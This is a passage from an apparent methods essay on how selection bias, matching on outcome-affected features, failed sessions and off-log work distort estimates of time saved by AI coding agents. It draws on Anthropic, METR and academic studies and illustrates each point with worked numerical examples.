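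The model assumes that people know their gains or can at least guess them, and interviews with AI users suggest that they do try to guess. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to give Claude work that was self-contained, easy to check or low-stakes, and to keep design decisions for themselves. Two gave examples of c in the model. One wouldn't normally use Claude on a task of less than 10 minutes, and another described a "cold start problem", in which bringing Claude up to date on the team's code takes longer than doing the job.

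They didn't choose tasks only for speed, though. Several handed over work they found dull, and on average they said they wouldn't have enjoyed doing 44% of what Claude helped them with. Dull tasks aren't necessarily the ones agents do quickly. To the extent that people delegate tasks because they're dull, the estimate from the logs is closer to the average treatment effect than the Roy model predicts.

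Staff at an AI company may also choose different tasks for AI than other people do. In the pilot that Anthropic described in August 2026, Stanford researchers found that over half of a sample of Claude conversations involved consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves.

### Selection inside a task category

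Selection remains a problem even when analysts sort sessions by type of task. A single O*NET entry can cover both a five-minute report and a five-day one, and the sessions analysts file under it are the ones somebody thought suited to AI. In Anthropic's 2025 study of chats, Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge that some selection of this kind is likely.

The choice of tasks and users matters most when Tamkin and McCrory extrapolate to the economy. They used Claude to estimate how workers in each occupation divide their time among their O*NET tasks (programmers, for instance, spend 23% of theirs writing and maintaining code). They then weighted the estimated speedup on each task by that share of time and by the occupation's share of all US wages, and added up the results. By this calculation, if everyone adopted current AI within ten years, US labor productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year.

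The method assumes no speedup for tasks that never appeared in the sample, which is cautious. For tasks that did appear, it applies the speedup from the logged instances to every instance, which can overstate the savings. If the 100 invented tasks were all examples of one O*NET entry, the method would estimate that AI saved 75 of the 100 hours. The worker actually saved 15 hours and could have saved at most 22.5 with that agent.

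Economists who use the same logs to measure which occupations AI affects face a related problem. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, distinguish two ways a log can differ from the workforce. First, it can overrepresent some occupations and underrepresent others. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment and produce 0.7% of conversations. Second, the tasks that people bring to AI may not be representative of the work in their occupation.

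An analyst can correct the mix of occupations in usage logs, because official statistics give each occupation's share of employment. Yin and Ogut did this for regressions that relate an occupation's exposure to AI to its employment. Correcting for selection shrank the estimated effect by 93% when the exposure scores came from Anthropic's data and by 42% when they came from Microsoft Copilot's. The outcome is employment, not time saved, so these percentages don't carry over to hours, but estimates of time saved can also depend on whose data is used.

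Tamkin and McCrory use wage shares, which makes much the same correction, so the surplus of programmers doesn't inflate their total in that way. Nobody can yet correct the mix of tasks within an occupation. Yin and Ogut point out that no representative survey records how workers divide their time among O*NET tasks, and collecting more conversations from the same platform wouldn't help.

### Early adopters and heavy users

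The same person can appear in a log many times. Of the seven METR staff in Deng's study, the heaviest user supplied nearly half of all the hours and had a time savings factor of 11.6. The median factor was 3.9, the plain average was about 5, and the average weighted by hours of use was about 8. All three are reasonable summaries. An AI company that samples sessions at random gets something like the weighted average, because people with more sessions are more likely to be sampled.

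Heavy users also work differently. Deng found that the heaviest user kept at least 2.3 main agents running at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. She also found that running more agents at once went with a higher factor, but she doesn't claim that it raises the factor. It may, or some people's work may come in separate pieces that suit several agents, in which case others would gain little from copying them.

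Early adopters can differ from their colleagues before they start using agents. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) surveyed 1,260 researchers, 20% of whom regularly used coding agents. The rate was 39% among economists and 4% among education researchers. Researchers with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names, and doctoral students and postdocs used them at more than twice the rate of tenured professors.

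Users had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they hadn't submitted more papers to journals. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that the early adopters may already have been more productive. Even the non-users in this comparison were probably more interested in AI than most, because the invitation offered access to a paid Claude plan.

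A log's source can exclude whole groups of workers. In the 2026 pilot, METR received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations. The conversations came from people on consumer plans who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, according to the company's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026). The sample contained no one on a Team or Enterprise plan. Developers whose employers buy those plans may well work on larger and older code than people who pay for Claude themselves.

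METR sampled use from before and after the release of a new model to compare the two. Its early results point to larger time savings with newer models. Part of that difference could come from which users switched first and which tasks they gave the new model.

### Expertise and success

Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions looked at how users' expertise relates to results. Claude read each session's transcript and rated the person's expertise at that task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never written Python can rate as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce.

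Claude also judged whether the session had succeeded. A "verified" success also required hard evidence, such as passing tests, a matching commit or the user's explicit approval. Anthropic counted a session as having hit trouble when the transcript contained evidence of a problem, such as errors, failed tests or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
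| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Abandoned after trouble | 19% | 5–7% (all others) |

Most of the difference in success is between novices and intermediate users, and experts do only slightly better than intermediates. The size of the gap depends on the measure, since verified success roughly doubles while partial success rises by about a fifth. The novices' 15% and the others' 91% are not comparable, because the first is a rate of verified success and the second a rate of partial success.

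Anthropic concludes that "success is determined by how well a person understands the problem", which is a causal claim, but the data show an association. The causal question is how the same session would have gone if the same person had known more or less. The study instead compares different people doing different tasks, which they chose themselves.

Task selection could produce the whole gap in verified success between novices and experts. Suppose an agent succeeds on 40% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, regardless of the user's expertise. If one in six of the novices' tasks is easy, they succeed 15% of the time. If three in four of the experts' tasks are easy, perhaps because experts can tell which tasks an agent can do, they succeed 32.5% of the time.

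To reduce this problem, Anthropic's researchers compared only sessions that matched in kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad type of occupation. They write that this will "partially address this worry", which is fair because the sorting in the invented case could still happen within such a group. Among inexpensive repairs to web applications in March, for example, experts may leave out the ones they expect an agent to botch.

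Anthropic's ratings of expertise and success are a separate reason for caution, because both come from the same transcript. Someone who asks Claude to run the tests looks more expert, and if they pass, the tests count as hard evidence of success. A person who did equally good work but checked it elsewhere would score lower on both. Similarly, managers had the highest rate of verified success in sessions that produced code, and Anthropic suggests this may be because they are more likely to say so when they get what they asked for.

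Knowing the subject probably makes a difference. Novices give up more often than experts after running into trouble, which fits the idea that experts are better at steering an agent back on course. But the size of the effect is unknown. Giving everyone the same tasks would remove the differences in task choice, and teaching the subject to a random half of a group of novices would isolate the effect of knowledge.

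A higher success rate doesn't necessarily mean more time saved. Experts would have finished the task sooner by hand, so an expert could succeed as often as an intermediate user but save fewer minutes.

### When selection hides gains

Selection can also make AI look less useful than it is. People often turn to an agent because they are stuck. In Anthropic's survey of its own staff, debugging was the most common daily use, reported by 55%, and some people said they spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. Usually that was because they had to clean up its code, but one said it helped them "persist on tasks that I previously would've given up on immediately". The log of such a task shows a long session, but the person would have abandoned the work without AI, so there may be no sensible no-AI time to compare it with.

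An invented example shows how the bias arises. A developer fixes ordinary bugs by hand in 60 minutes each and uses an agent only for the hardest ones, which take 75 minutes with the agent but would take three hours by hand. An analyst who compares average times finds that bugs take 25% longer to fix with AI, even though the agent cut the time on those bugs by 58%.

Suppose a developer struggles with a bug for two hours, then pastes everything learned so far into an agent and has a fix 20 minutes later. Finishing by hand would have taken another two hours, so the agent saved 83% of the remaining time. A model judge that reads a short conversation and an eleven-line change might estimate that the work would have taken 40 minutes without AI, which gives a saving of 50%.

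In the first case, the tasks done with AI would have gone differently from the other tasks even without AI. This difference is separate from selection on gains and can outweigh it. *MTE as Generator* (Heckman 2022) gives a numerical example in which a treatment raises the outcome by 0.235 for the people who choose it and by 0.200 for people in general. Comparing those who chose it with those who didn't gives only 0.173, because the people who chose it would have done 0.063 worse than the others without it, and the comparison subtracts that disadvantage from their gain.

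Unfamiliar work also pushes estimates down. Some of the Anthropic engineers reported using Claude mainly for things they knew little about, such as Git or Linux problems. A judge that assumes an experienced engineer is doing the work, as Deng's did, will underestimate how long these users would have needed without Claude. Deng suspected the opposite error for staff working in their own specialty.

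As with task length, a change in what people bring to an agent can change the estimated saving by itself. In Anthropic's Claude Code data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while data analysis and writing grew. If problems people were stuck on had been lowering the average estimated saving, this shift would have raised it even if the agent had not improved. An analyst can use matching to compare repairs only with other repairs, but a log rarely records how long someone had been stuck before opening the session.

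## Does matching similar sessions remove the bias?

Matching replaces a model judge's estimate of the no-AI time with the time someone spent on similar work without AI. For the date fix, an analyst would look for a similar bug in the same project that a developer fixed by hand, and compare the two times. An AI company's usage log holds only work done with AI, so the analyst needs a source that records both kinds of work, such as an employer's task tracker or a public code repository.

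### Building a matched comparison

The analyst chooses recorded features that could affect how long a task takes, such as the project, the developer's seniority, the kind of task and the month. The analyst then pairs each AI-assisted task with an unassisted one that has the same or similar features. The estimated saving is the average difference in time across the pairs.

Exact matching pairs two tasks only if they are the same on every feature, so many tasks soon have no match as features are added. Twenty projects, four levels of seniority, six kinds of task and twelve months make 5,760 combinations. Even 10,000 unassisted tasks would average fewer than two per combination, and some combinations would have none.

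A propensity score reduces all the features to one number, the estimated probability that a task with those features goes to AI. If junior developers' bug fixes and senior developers' documentation both go to the agent 70% of the time, the analyst can pair a bug fix that went to the agent with a documentation task that didn't. The tasks in a pair can differ, but over many pairs the two groups end up with the same mix of features. Rosenbaum and Rubin showed in 1983 that if it is fair to compare tasks with identical features, it is also fair to compare tasks with identical scores, as Imbens and Xu (2024) recount in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

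Some studies of coding agents combine exact and approximate matching. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) compares different kinds of agent-written pull request. It requires exact agreement on several features, picks the nearest partner on one more, and discards pairs that are further apart than a fixed limit, called the caliper. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) paired agents' pull requests with human ones from the same repository, created within 90 days of each other and as close as possible in size. They compared how well each pull request was tested, not how long it took. Few public studies can measure time, because public repositories show when somebody opened a pull request but not when the work began.

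### The saving and the mismatch

The matched difference is the average time of the unassisted matches minus T1, the average time of the assisted tasks. It has two parts:

matched difference = true saving + mismatch

- True saving = T0 of the assisted tasks − T1
- Mismatch = T0 of the unassisted matches − T0 of the assisted tasks

In an invented example with three pairs, all times are in minutes.

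| Assisted task | T1 | Match's time | Task's own T0 | Matched difference | True saving | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login error | 20 | 90 | 60 | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| Report layout | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Slow search | 40 | 120 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| Average | 30 | 90 | 70 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The analyst sees only T1 and the matched session's time, and reports a saving of 60 minutes out of 90, or 67%. The agent saved only 40 minutes out of 70, or 57%. If the developers had given the agent their harder tasks instead, the mismatch would have been negative and the reported saving too small.

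The mismatch disappears if, among tasks with the same recorded features, the ones people gave to AI would have taken as long by hand, on average, as the ones they did by hand. Statisticians call this condition unconfoundedness. Nobody can check it directly, because the log doesn't record T0, the time a task would take by hand, for assisted tasks.

Under this condition, developers can choose tasks by how much time the agent saves (selection on gains) without biasing the estimate, as long as T0 stays balanced. Suppose two bugs would each take an hour by hand, and the developer gives the agent the one it can fix in ten minutes. The other bug is a fair match, and the estimated saving of 50 minutes is right for the assisted bug. The estimate is the effect of treatment on the treated, so it covers only the tasks given to the agent.

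### How matching has done against experiments

Labour economists have tested whether statistical adjustment can correct for mismatched groups. They replace a randomized trial's control group with people from ordinary surveys, then check whether the adjusted estimate matches the trial's result. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with National Supported Work, a US programme that trained people with very poor job prospects. The trial showed that training raised later annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. With the survey groups, the regressions of the time often gave large negative estimates. The men in the surveys had earned an average of $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial.

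In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reanalyzed the data using only the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record. They used propensity scores to discard survey members who didn't resemble the trainees, and their estimates came close to the trial's result for that subset, $1,794. But when Smith and Todd went back to LaLonde's original sample of men, which lacks the 1974 earnings, the estimates again didn't match the trial's result.

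Imbens and Xu have since reanalysed the data with ten methods, some of them based on machine learning. After they removed people without good counterparts, the methods mostly gave similar estimates. For the Dehejia and Wahba subset and one survey, the estimates centred on the trial's figure of $1,911. With the other survey, the estimates were all negative, while the trial's figure there was $306. Those estimates had wide margins of error. For LaLonde's original men, most estimates were negative with either survey.

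They also ran a placebo test, estimating the training's "effect" on 1975 earnings, which it couldn't have changed because it hadn't yet begun. With the survey groups, every method found a large negative effect. The trainees and survey members still differed in some way that the other recorded features didn't capture, even in the subset where the main estimates were about right. Without the trial, nobody could have known which subset's estimates to trust.

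Agreement between matching methods is therefore no better a guarantee that the bias is gone than agreement between model judges. A long record of the same outcome before the treatment does seem to help. A study of lottery winners that had six earlier years of earnings data passed its placebo tests easily. For developers, the nearest equivalent would be a record of how long their earlier tasks took, which few companies keep.

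### Difficulty, urgency and familiarity

A log might show that two bug fixes come from the same project, developer and month and that each changed eleven lines, but not that one bug took two minutes to find and the other took two days. If people give the easy bugs to AI, the matched unassisted tasks are harder than the assisted ones, and the estimated saving is too large. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that open-source pull requests written by people with AI close faster than those written by people or agents alone, and suggests that this may be because people using AI mostly choose easy tasks.

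Urgency can have the same effect. A developer with a release due that afternoon may open an agent and also ignore email until the fix is done. Both make the fix faster, but the analyst attributes the whole time saving to the agent.

Familiarity can bias the estimate the other way, since an analyst may match people who use AI for unfamiliar work with people who know that work well. Comparing each developer only with themselves doesn't solve this, because the same person knows some parts of a program better than others. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) pairs AI-assisted and unassisted sessions by the same 22 developers, though it measures an outcome other than time. It still lists task selection as the problem "least fixable by any amount of data".

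Asking people before they start how long a task would take without AI would help, because their forecasts contain information about difficulty that no log of finished work does. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomized trial, in which developers made such a forecast for each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. For the tasks they then did without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59, so the forecasts explained only about a third of the variation.

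Even small differences in difficulty can change the estimated effect of AI. In a trial with 246 tasks, by chance, the tasks with AI allowed were forecast to take slightly longer, 116 minutes against 106. Lijo replicated the analysis and found that tasks took 34% longer with AI before adjusting for this imbalance, and 19% or 24% longer after, depending on how the tasks are averaged. The imbalance could be much larger when people choose which tasks go to AI.

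### When few people work without AI

Matching also needs overlap: every kind of task in the AI group must sometimes occur without AI. Suppose a company's developers wrote 1,000 tests last month, 950 of them with an agent. The other 50 were for confidential code that the agent isn't allowed to read. An analyst could match all 950 to those 50 by reusing each of the 50 many times, but the comparison would mostly reflect how confidential code differs from other code.

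The usual remedy is trimming, which drops the assisted tasks that have no good counterpart. Imbens and Xu lost 21 of 185 trainees when they trimmed one version of the job-training data. Studies of coding agents can lose far more. Dautovi and Wu sampled 3,760 agent pull requests, found no eligible human partner for 2,194 of them, and kept 1,454 complete pairs, or 39% of the sample. Only about 56% of the matches were in the same size class, and the rest used the closest size available.

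Part of the loss comes from excluding human pull requests by anyone who had used an agent in the same repository. Dautovi and Wu did this because some of those pull requests might have been secretly written with AI, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are and shrink any estimate of time saved toward zero. The exclusion removed many candidates in projects with a single maintainer, who was often the person running the agent.

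After trimming, the estimated saving covers only the kinds of task that people still sometimes do by hand. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps least, since people with access to an agent have some reason for not using it. A trimmed estimate could therefore be right for the remaining tasks but too low for AI-assisted work as a whole. The problem is likely to get worse. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to join its new experiment because they didn't want to work without AI.

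### Features that the agent changes

Analysts often match on the size of a change, because longer changes usually take longer to write. But using an agent can itself affect the size of the change. METR's trial randomly assigned whether AI was allowed on each task, so Thomas Kwa of METR could estimate this effect by comparing the two kinds of task for the ten developers who had completed both. Pull requests had about 1.83 times as many added lines when AI was allowed (95% interval 1.22 to 2.57). Kwa calls the 1.83 estimate "sketchy", and it comes from early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues instead measured lines per hour of forecast work and found 47% more with AI, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

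Suppose a task needs 100 lines and 100 minutes by hand, and an agent writes 183 lines for it in 50 minutes. The true saving is 50%. An analyst who matches on length will pair it with an unassisted task of 183 lines, which takes 183 minutes at the same pace. The saving then appears to be 133 of 183 minutes, or 73%. Of those 133 minutes, 50 are true saving and 83 come from the mismatch.

| Lines the agent writes for each line by hand | Match's time | Apparent saving | True saving |
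|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 min | 50% | 50% |
| 1.22 | 122 min | 59% | 50% |
| 1.83 | 183 min | 73% | 50% |
| 2.57 | 257 min | 81% | 50% |

If time by hand is proportional to length, matching on length multiplies the estimated time savings factor by the factor by which the agent inflates the line count. With an inflation of 1.83, an agent that saved no time would seem to save 45%. Some of the extra lines may be useful, such as additional tests, and make the output more valuable, but the developer still needed only 100 minutes to do the original task.

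Dividing every agent's line count by 1.83 wouldn't fix this, because the count depends on both the size of the change people request and how much code the agent writes for it, and the balance between the two differs by agent. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in public GitHub data tend to be smaller than human ones, with fewer lines added and fewer files touched. People probably ask agents for smaller changes, and the agents may then write more code than a person would for each one. Codex and Claude Code varied more in how much they added than Copilot did.

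Matching on session length is even worse, because session length is the outcome the analyst wants to compare. If the analyst matches every 20-minute assisted session with a 20-minute unassisted one, the estimated time saving is zero, whatever the agent did.

The same problem arises when a regression holds a feature constant. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) followed 16,223 Microsoft engineers for 43 weeks in 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks with one another. For the same number of hours spent coding and browsing, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot, a coding assistant, heavily than in weeks when they didn't use it. Holding hours constant accounts for the possibility that people use Copilot more when they work more, but Copilot can also change how many hours people spend coding. The researchers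 acknowledge this and call the result an efficiency effect, meaning more output for the same measured effort, rather than the tool's total effect.

Sessions can be safely matched on features settled before the agent started, such as the project, the developer, the date, the text of the bug report and any forecast of how long the fix would take. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* leaves the number of changed application lines out of its caliper because that number is not settled until the work is done. However, it adjusts for the number in a later statistical model, which can bring the bias back.

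### Sessions that end in failure

Finished changes are easy to compare, so analysts tend to keep sessions that end in a commit or a merged pull request and drop the rest. Suppose a developer gives an agent ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. Seven succeed in 30 minutes each. The developer abandons the other three after 40 minutes each and then does them by hand. If the analyst keeps only the successes, the measured saving is 50%. If the analyst counts all ten tasks, the successes took 210 minutes and the failures took 300, for a total of 510 minutes instead of 600, and the saving is 15%.

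The lost 120 minutes may not appear anywhere in the data. If the task tracker counts only the final hour of each failed task, those three tasks look like ordinary unassisted work and can be matched with the successes. People also abandon tasks they are doing by hand, and leaving those out makes unassisted work look faster than it is. The direction of the bias depends on whether assisted or unassisted work loses more time to failures.

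Leaving out unfinished work can also bias a comparison if one group had less time to finish. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) compares how long agent and human pull requests stay open, using only those already merged or closed. The median human pull request had 36 days to be merged or closed, while the median agent one had 50. Slow human pull requests were therefore more likely to be left out than slow agent ones, which makes the human ones look quicker.

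A trial can lose tasks too, but its researchers start with a list of the tasks they assigned. In METR's trial, developers failed to finish 13 tasks and deliberately dropped another 24, 11 of them because they turned out to be too hard. Becker and colleagues could count those tasks and check whether they affected the result. A log analyst could do something similar by starting from every task that people opened in a given month, including the ones they never finished.

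### A matched study of Claude Code pull requests

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares Claude Code's pull requests with human ones by the same developers in the same repositories. The researchers found the agent's pull requests by searching GitHub for a line of text that Claude Code adds to their descriptions. Their search between February and April 2025 found 743 that were no longer open, and the final comparison included 567 of each kind. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. The study doesn't estimate hours saved, but a study of hours could use the same design.

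Comparing pull requests from the same authors and repositories removes differences between people, such as skill, and between projects, such as how strict the reviewers are, but the tasks can still differ. The researchers classified 213 agent and 221 human pull requests by purpose, and some purposes were much more common in one group than in the other.

| Purpose (a pull request can have several) | Agent | Human |
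|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Restructuring code | 24.9% | 14.9% |
| Documentation | 22.1% | 14.0% |
| Tests | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| Routine upkeep | 3.8% | 10.4% |

Watanabe and colleagues reasonably present these differences as a finding about how people use agents. They would be a problem for a comparison of time, because writing tests and restructuring code may take more or less time than upkeep. Also matching pull requests by purpose would fix only part of the problem. About 40% of the agent's pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human ones, and many combined a new feature or a bug fix with tests. If a person would have written the same feature without tests, the "tests" label is itself a result of using the agent.

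The researchers also dropped 176 of the 743 agent pull requests, nearly a quarter, because their authors hadn't written enough pull requests by hand. This probably removes the people who rely on the agent most. To find enough matches for the rest, the researchers went back as far as April 2024, so some of the human work comes from an earlier stage of each project. They also counted a pull request as human if it lacked the Claude Code line, even if its author had used another AI tool.

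The study does better on the other two conditions, because it doesn't match on the number of lines and it keeps rejected pull requests as well as accepted ones. But it can't include sessions that never led to a pull request, which is where an agent's worst failures would be.

### How wrong would the match have to be?

No test can show that the mismatch between assisted tasks and their matches is zero, but an analyst can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. The simplest version needs only the two average times. If assisted tasks took 50 minutes and their matches took 100, the apparent saving is 50%. Mismatch would explain all of that saving if the assisted tasks would have averaged 50 minutes even without the agent.

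| T0 of the assisted tasks, as a share of their matches' time | True saving |
|---|---|
| 125% | 60% |
| 100% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 50% | 0% |

If developers gave the agent tasks a quarter easier than the ones they kept, the saving is 33%. The 55% row is roughly what matching on length would produce if agents wrote 1.83 lines for every line a developer would write by hand.

Paul Rosenbaum's bounds measure how strongly people would have to favour naturally quicker tasks when choosing where to use AI for that choice to explain the result. Suppose the AI-assisted task took less time in 140 of 200 matched pairs. If the agent made no difference and chance had decided which task in each pair got AI, we would expect about 100. Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which the odds of using AI can differ between two tasks that look the same on record. With Γ = 1.8, the naturally quicker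 task could be the one done with AI in up to 64% of pairs. That would produce about 129 such pairs on average, and 140 or more about one time in twenty. Hidden selection is therefore unlikely to explain the result unless Γ is above about 1.8. A log with 20,000 pairs and the same proportion would raise this limit only to about 2.3, because more data reduces chance error but not selection.

Whether 1.8 is a lot depends on how strongly people select tasks for the agent. Watanabe and colleagues classified pull requests matched by author and repository. The odds that one came from the agent were nearly five times as high if it involved tests, and nearly twice as high if it involved restructuring. An unrecorded trait that strong could explain away the result from the 140 pairs, although the bounds describe the worst case, in which the trait almost completely determines which task takes longer.

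Epidemiologists apply the same idea to ratios with the E-value, which is R + √(R × (R − 1)) for a ratio R above 1. The Microsoft result of 40.5% more pull requests is a ratio of 1.405, which gives an E-value of about 2.2. To explain the whole result, some unrecorded condition, such as having easy tasks that week, would have to be at least 2.2 times as common in heavy-use weeks as in weeks without Copilot, and would have to multiply the number of pull requests by at least 2.2. Those are demanding requirements, so easy weeks probably don't explain the whole increase. A weaker condition, 1.5 times as common and raising output by half, could still cut the 40.5% to about 25%.

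Heilman and colleagues didn't report such a figure, but they ran placebo tests. An engineer's use of Copilot for coding predicted only about 1% to 2% more pull requests by teammates, which suggests that team-wide busy periods don't explain the result. Use of Microsoft's AI assistant in programs such as Word and Excel predicted almost no change in the engineer's own pull requests. Neither test would detect a week in which one engineer had easier work, which the researchers acknowledge could still bias the result.

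An analyst of usage logs could report the break-even mismatch, Γ or the E-value next to the estimated saving, and then show how much the estimate changes when sessions are also matched on one more recorded feature. Dautovi and Wu did something similar for their testing measure. The pull requests in each pair already came from the same repository and period, but 29.7% of the agent pull requests linked to a reported issue, compared with 11.6% of the human ones, and the agent ones included tests more often. Adjusting for those two features and for size shrank the gaps between agents and humans by 34% to 60%. An agent can affect a pull request's size and whether it includes tests, so the adjustment may have removed some of the agents' real effect along with the mismatch.

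## What work happens outside the session?

Model judges and matching both estimate T0, the no-AI time. Logs have a timestamp for every message, so they record part of T1, the time people spend on the task with AI. They miss the work people often do on the task after the session ends.

An analyst can measure most of this with records from outside the log, though each kind of record has a weakness.

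| Work outside the session | How to measure it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and checking the output | Activity records from the editor and browser, or asking people at random moments what they are doing | An open file may have nobody reading it |
| Fixing the output by hand | Compare the agent's last version with the version the developer committed | Shows lines changed, not minutes |
| Starting again after a failed session | Link sessions by the same person on the same problem, add up their time and count T0 once | The person may have switched to another tool |
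| Review by colleagues | Times at which reviewers open a change and comment on it | Includes time when the reviewer was doing something else |
| Later bug fixes | Trace each fix back to the change that caused the bug | Some bugs surface after the study ends |

Only the review and bug-fixing time beyond what hand-written code would need should be subtracted from the agent's gain. Colleagues review hand-written code too, and developers also introduce bugs when they work without an agent, so the analyst needs the same measurements for work done by hand.

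### A ledger for one task

In an invented example, a developer asks an agent to add a "download as spreadsheet" button to a report page. The session takes 30 minutes, and a judge correctly estimates that the task would have taken 90 minutes without the agent (T0), so the saving calculated from the log is 60 minutes. The ledger covers work on the button from the first attempt until it works for customers.

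| Work | Minutes with the agent | Minutes by hand | Saving so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logged session, or writing the code by hand | 30 | 90 | 60 |
| An earlier session that failed | 15 | 0 | 45 |
| Reading and testing the change afterwards | 15 | 0 | 30 |
| Fixing the column order by hand | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| A colleague's review | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Later bug fixes | 15 | 5 | 0 |

Each item is small, but together they use up the whole hour. The developer would still reasonably report a saving, having spent 70 minutes instead of 90 on the button before handing it over. The colleague and whoever fixes the bug spend the rest of the time.

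This example is one unlucky session. How much the average saving shrinks depends on how often each kind of work outside the session occurs and how long it takes, and the evidence is much better for some kinds than for others.

### Checking and correcting

Most of the evidence on checking comes from scientists. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analyzed over half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. The scientists followed up after about a third of their requests, asking for clarification, checking or revision. Within the same kind of scientific task, they followed up more often when the request needed more expertise.

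These follow-ups are in the log, so an analyst can include them in T1. But a scientist who checks an answer by rerunning an analysis or opening the cited paper sends no message. The one-third figure also includes requests for clarification, which aren't checks. It therefore suggests that people don't simply accept the output, but it's a poor guide to how many minutes they spend checking it.

Surveys can also miss work done outside the session. 许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, a Chinese news article on the study, reports that OpenAI also surveyed 251 of these scientists. They thought AI let them finish research tasks nearly twice as fast, and about 45% said that the time they spend checking or correcting answers limits its value. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week,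 but also a substantial need to verify output. It matters a lot whether they had already subtracted verification time from the 7 hours. People asked how much time AI saves may well think of how quickly it produced a draft and forget how long they spent checking it.

Some data exist on how often people correct an agent's code by hand. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) audited 325 merged pull requests that a public dataset attributes to coding agents, using the commits to see who wrote the code. The agent made every substantive change in 67% of them, the agent and a person both made substantive changes in 22%, and a person made them all in 6%. The rest were unclear. People therefore wrote some of the code in more than a quarter of these pull requests, though some of that was probably planned division of labor rather than repair. A judge that reads only the finished change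 would credit all of the code to the agent.

### Sessions that fail

When a developer gives up on a session and starts a new one, the failed attempt can distort the estimate in two ways. Its minutes may be missing from T1, as in the ledger, and its output may count as extra work. Amy Deng of METR warns that her judge misses retries and cases where a later session undoes earlier progress, because it read each transcript in isolation. Suppose a developer quits a session without comment, and the judge counts it as a success and estimates T0 at 90 minutes. The next morning the developer gets the same feature working in a new session, and the judge estimates 90 minutes again. The two estimates add up to 180 minutes of unassisted work for a 90-minute feature.

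In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic tried to correct for failed tasks. It had Claude judge whether each task succeeded, and multiplied the time saving for each kind of task by that kind's success rate before extrapolating to the economy. This lowered the implied gain in US labor productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points a year to 1.2 for the chat service and 1.0 for the API, through which companies build Claude into their own software.

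The details of the adjustment matter. Anthropic measures savings on a log scale, so multiplying by the success rate p turns a time savings factor F into F^p. Take tasks that need 60 minutes by hand and 15 with the agent, and let the agent succeed two times out of three. The factor of 4 becomes 4^(2/3), or about 2.5. Now add up the minutes instead. Every task costs 15 minutes with the agent, and one in three then costs another 60 by hand, which is 35 minutes on average and a factor of 1.7. In general, if every failure means starting over by hand,

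adjusted factor = 1 / (1/F + 1 − p).

Anthropic's version is more favorable to AI because it assumes a failed task takes as long as it would have without AI, and leaves out the time lost on the attempt. The company argues that workers may use AI only for the parts of a task where it works, so a 67% success rate would mean that AI helps with two-thirds of the job. That is reasonable for a user who knows in advance which parts those are.

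If users don't know, the formula limits the factor to 3 at a success rate of two-thirds, however fast the agent is. Anthropic reports that complex requests save more time than simple ones, even after discounting for a success rate that falls from 70% for the simplest requests to 66% for college-level ones. But if failures mean starting over, the raw factors of 9 for high-school-level prompts and 12 for college-level prompts both fall to about 2.4, which removes the advantage of complex requests.

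Many failed chats leave a usable draft, so starting over is the worst case for a failure that the user notices. The limit is more worrying for long jobs. On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, which would cap the factor at 1.8 on the work with the most time to save. On the chat service, success fell much more slowly with length, perhaps because users can correct Claude along the way. These rates predate the models people use now, and better agents fail less often.

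Neither adjustment covers the time people spend checking the successful tasks. Claude rated success from the transcript alone, so a task still counts as a success even if somebody found an error in it a week later.

### What happens to the code later

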